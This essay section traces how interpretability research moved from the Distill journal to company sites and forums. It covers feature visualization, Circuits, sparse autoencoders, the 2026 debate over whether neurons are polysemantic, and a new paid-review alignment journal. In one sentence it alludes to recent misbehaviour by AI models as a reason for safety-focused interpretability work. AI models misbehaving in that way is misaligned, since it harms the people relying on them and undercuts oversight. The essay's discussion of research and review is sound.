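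A record of how authors and editors spent their hours would do much to settle this question. If most of the time went on drawing and programming, better tools or junior staff could have reduced their workload. If it went on finding the right explanation, Distill needed either more experienced people or a lower standard. Figures for submissions and rejections would also help. Many good but slightly unpolished submissions would mean that the standard was keeping work out, while only a few would support the editors' view that hardly anyone was writing such articles.

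To find out whether the polish was worth the effort, someone would have to give readers plain and polished versions of the same explanation and test what they learned. Oderinwale recommended collecting such comprehension data, partly to persuade funders. Distill's editors reported views and citations, which don't measure how much readers learned.

A new journal for AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, may partly test whether money would help. In *An alignment journal features and policies*, its founders say they plan to pay reviewers and have a reviewer write a public summary of each accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses. That would reward some of the work that Distill's editors did without pay, although writing a summary takes much less time than helping an author rebuild an article.

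## What did interpretability publishing take from Distill?

Distill's editors stopped publishing the journal in 2021, but the interpretability research that had appeared in it continued in the same style of article. Much of that research belongs to one line of work, and Olah was an author at every stage of it, most recently at Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models.

### From single neurons to circuits

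*Feature Visualization* (2017) dealt with the neurons of an image-recognition network. A neuron in this sense is a small unit that combines numbers from the previous layer and puts out one number, its activation. To find out what a neuron responds to, Olah and two colleagues started with an image of random noise, *x*, and repeatedly changed the pixels so that the neuron's activation, *a*, went up:

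x ← x + η∇a(x)

Feature visualization works like gradient descent, except that it changes the image instead of the network, and each step increases a neuron's activation. Without further constraints the result is mostly noise, so the paper added some, such as requiring the neuron to keep responding when the image was shifted or rotated slightly. The pictures showed edges in the early layers, then textures, and later parts of objects. A printed article has room for only a handful of them, but on a web page readers could look through many more and judge whether the paper had shown only the prettiest.

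A picture of what a neuron detects doesn't show whether the network used that neuron in a particular decision. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) therefore combined such pictures with attribution, a family of methods that estimate how much each part of a network contributed to an answer. Readers could point at part of a photograph of a dog and a cat and see which detectors were active there and which of those supported the label "Labrador retriever". Much of the paper's contribution was this interface, which a PDF could only have described.

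In *Activation Atlas* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues moved from single neurons to whole patterns of activation. They took a huge number of these patterns, placed similar ones close together on a map, and drew a picture for each area. Readers could explore it like an online street map. The atlas also exposed odd shortcuts, such as the network's association of woks with noodles. Adding noodles to a picture of a frying pan could make the network label it a wok.

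The Circuits thread, which began in 2020, turned to the connections between neurons. *Zoom In* traced how a car detector drew on detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels. The thread took short articles, so researchers could publish such findings one at a time.

*Zoom In* also described the problem of polysemantic neurons, which respond to things with no obvious connection, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. It suggested that a network might store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across several of them, and called this superposition. As evidence, it showed a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons.

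### A company's own site

In December 2021, less than six months after the hiatus editorial, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which applied the same approach to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. They studied very small transformers, with at most two layers, and found components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. They named the Distill thread as their predecessor.

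Anthropic's interpretability team explains on the home page of its *Transformer Circuits Thread* that interpretability benefits a lot from interactive articles, such as *Activation Atlas*. The team says it would previously have submitted its work to Distill. Because the journal was on hiatus, the team followed David Ha's practice of simply making a website for a research project.

Articles in the Transformer Circuits Thread look much like Distill's, with interactive diagrams and the authors, affiliations and date at the top. They also keep a few of Distill's journal conventions. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) includes a ready-made citation that lists the Thread as the "journal".

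But the site belongs to one company. Olah had once wanted a journal partly because a company's blog excludes people who work elsewhere, and the new site has the same drawback. Anthropic said it might add collaborations with other institutions, but both of these articles list only Anthropic as an affiliation. Nobody outside the company decides what appears there, either. Distill's acting editors may have belonged to Olah's circle, but they could have rejected an article.

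In exchange, the researchers got as much space as they wanted. Bricken and colleagues set out to untangle polysemantic neurons in a one-layer language model. They trained a second, simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations **x** of 512 neurons as a sum of "features":

**x** ≈ **b** + Σ fᵢ(**x**)**d**ᵢ

Each **d**ᵢ is a direction in the space of activations, fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present, and **b** is a constant. The training penalised the autoencoder for using many features at once, so that only a few would be active on any piece of text. The researchers tried dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features and examined one with 4,096 in detail. Some features responded to Arabic script, for example, and others to DNA sequences.

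"Towards Monosemanticity" admits that its authors had no satisfactory way to measure whether they had found good features, and that they were to some extent "wandering in the dark". This makes the paper's format unusually valuable, because readers can browse all 4,096 features, including the dull and confusing ones, whereas a conference paper with a page limit would have had to show only a selection.

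Bricken and colleagues also borrowed from Distill's discussion articles by inviting outside researchers to comment. One of them, Neel Nanda, replicated the main result on a different small model, which few journal reviewers would do. Nanda found many interpretable features, but more than half of all the features were active on fewer than one in 10,000 pieces of text, and nearly all of these rare features were the same feature, which Nanda couldn't interpret. But Bricken and colleagues chose the commenters from people with whom they had already discussed the results, and Nanda had been a lead author of Anthropic's 2021 article.

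The site also made it easy to publish small results quickly. Distill's editors had worried that their standards made authors hold results back, and Anthropic's team did the opposite by publishing informal updates, many of them monthly. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved way to read out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. In the introduction to that update, the team asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's brief remarks at a lab meeting. Another Anthropic team followed this approach when it started the *Alignment Science Blog* for notes and early findings that it doesn't think warrant a full publication.

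A company's site is also likely to follow the company's priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that over the past year Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to understand networks completely to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. There are good reasons for this, including recent misbehaviour by AI models that needs investigating. But researchers elsewhere who still want to understand networks completely can't expect Anthropic's site to serve as their journal.

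### Did polish go with sound findings?

Distill's articles were beautiful, but their claims still needed testing. Several research groups ran controlled experiments on feature visualization, the method from the 2017 article.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people pictures that strongly or weakly activated part of a network, then asked them which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. With Olah and colleagues' synthetic pictures, participants were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With the much simpler method of showing ordinary photographs that had the same effect on the network, they were right 92 per cent of the time.

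Olah and colleagues had argued that synthetic pictures have a different advantage, because they separate what causes a neuron to respond from what tends to appear alongside the cause. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They covered up different parts of a photograph and asked people which change would affect a neuron more. People were right about 60 per cent of the time without help and about two thirds of the time with synthetic pictures, but natural photographs helped about as much.

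Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed in *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023) that feature visualizations could also be misleading. They deliberately altered networks so that the visualizations showed patterns unrelated to how the networks processed ordinary photographs. They also found that normal networks process synthetic images quite differently from natural ones.

These results are evidence against one method for image networks, and against relying on it alone. They are much weaker evidence about Distill as a journal. Distill also published work that examined interpretability methods critically, such as an article by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee on how an apparently minor choice affects attribution.

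The problem is much wider than feature visualization. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several popular interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparently meaningful brain activity using standard statistics. Meloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and state how uncertain it is.

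Authors can run such tests without a journal. For example, Bricken and colleagues used models with shuffled weights for comparison. But an outside reviewer can insist on a comparison that the authors would rather skip.

The superposition example in *Zoom In* is a better test of Distill itself, and Cammarata, one of the paper's authors, now rejects it. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the car feature wasn't hidden among the dog neurons, because nothing later in the network reads that combination back out. Cammarata calls it "ordinary generalization and composition". *Zoom In* showed no other circuit of this kind, Cammarata never saw another, and to Cammarata's knowledge nobody has published one.

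If Cammarata is right, a striking example in a prominent article helped persuade researchers to use sparse autoencoders instead of studying neurons directly. The example may have been persuasive partly because it was so clearly explained. A reviewer could have asked for a second one. But the authors had presented their main claims as speculative, and later researchers had other reasons to believe in superposition, including experiments on small artificial models.

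### The argument about neurons in 2026

Cammarata's essay started a debate that shows where interpretability research now appears. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, published the essay, about a 65-minute read, on the company's website. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that, in one open language model, about 90 per cent of these halves have one main job and another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs.

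Cammarata presented the essay as an informal working hypothesis and mentioned that "early reviewers" had wanted at least a rough number. This seems to have been the kind of informal review that Distill's editors recommended in 2021, with no editor who could reject the essay.

A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on November 10. The team switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in a model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also wrote descriptions of neurons that allowed another AI model to predict, with 95 per cent accuracy, whether a neuron would respond to a passage. Goodfire published this paper on its own site too.

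Then, on November 23, Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog published partly similar findings. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it respond. One neuron responds to inputs that seem unrelated, but adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Given the blog's stated purpose, this is best read as an early research note, which Anthropic itself decided to publish.

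Critics responded quickly, mostly on the discussion forum LessWrong. Four days after Goodfire's technical paper, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praised the paper's detail and graphics but pointed out that nobody outside the major AI companies could tell whether the techniques worked on models with secret designs. Two weeks later, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) noted that Goodfire's sparsity figures came from a single model and repeated the measurement on 23 models.

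The new test measured how many neurons each model needed to keep the rise in error within the same 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number needed for each piece of text rose about twentyfold, so someone who wants to explain a single step has many more neurons to consider in a larger model.

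A good reviewer might have noticed that Goodfire had used only one model, but probably wouldn't have tested 23 models. The best argument for publishing first is that interested readers may do more checking than any reviewer a journal could assign, and they can begin at once. But Distill's editors could display an ignored criticism beside the article, while readers of Goodfire's paper have to find the LessWrong post themselves.

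Peer-reviewed venues still publish on the same question. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which Arora, Wu and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, found that neurons gave as sparse a description of a language model as sparse autoencoders did. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, published in the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research in 2025, found that in AlexNet, an older image network, neurons were worse than combinations of activations, both at capturing what the network did and at making sense to people. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, published in the same journal in 2026, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues compared neurons with learned features in experiments with human observers.

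Neither peer-reviewed nor self-published papers have settled whether neurons are polysemantic. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026), published on Anthropic's thread, still starts from the premise that they are. The papers study different networks and define a clean neuron in different ways, so some of the disagreement may be about definitions.

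The case for review is strongest for work that attracts less attention. Cammarata's essay went viral, so people checked it. A post with fewer readers might get no expert criticism, and a reader from another field couldn't easily tell whether experts had found no problems or hadn't looked. Self-publication also lets a company choose which of its results to release. Journals can't force a company to submit unwelcome results, but they can ask about missing comparisons in those it submits.

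### A different kind of journal

The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new venue for AI alignment research, make a similar complaint about online forums. They think forums are very fast but give most work little expert review and do nothing to reward the experts who provide it. They also think that traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with alignment, and that conference reviewers are rushed and poorly motivated.

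The founders' solution is to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper. Under one proposed scale, a standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one delivered two weeks early would earn $1,500 if the reviewer also wrote the public summary. In a trial for a conference's proceedings, which used lower rates, reviews cost about $850 per paper. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to reply to authors afterwards, so the founders may need to pay for those replies too.

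The plan was to pay reviewers but not editors, which seems to risk the exhaustion that stopped Distill. Unlike Distill's editors, though, these editors are supposed to moderate the discussion and leave the detailed work to reviewers, and they don't have to redesign diagrams.

The founders wrote that Distill's "post-mortem is well taken" and that they had no current plans for interactive content, because the modest benefit didn't justify the large effort. They wanted articles that read well in a browser but were prepared to launch with plain PDFs.

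The Alignment Journal also divides power more formally than Distill did. Eight senior editors control scholarly decisions, two managing editors run operations, and seven advisers stay out of ordinary editorial decisions. An adviser can also serve as ombudsman and hear complaints about the editors. People from the big AI companies still take part, alongside academics and researchers from independent organisations. One senior editor leads a team at Google DeepMind, and one adviser works at OpenAI. Another adviser, Geoffrey Irving, co-wrote Distill's article on why AI safety needs social scientists.

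It differs most from Distill in scope. Its editors will reject, without review, interpretability results that report what researchers found in a model "without a formal claim about what such findings can establish". They expect a contribution to still matter without the particular model or dataset it used. *Activation Atlas* would probably fail this test, and so would much of the Circuits thread, which examined a single network closely. The rule could prevent some mistakes of the dead-salmon kind, but it would also exclude careful description, which often leads researchers to formal claims worth making.

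The journal is more welcoming to research distillers because it doesn't require strict novelty and will accept syntheses that give readers real insight. Authors must post a preprint first, so the journal adds review to self-publication without replacing it.

When the journal announced its editors in 2026, it was considering only invited papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. The founders had also promised a post about the lessons of Distill, but the announcement didn't include those lessons.
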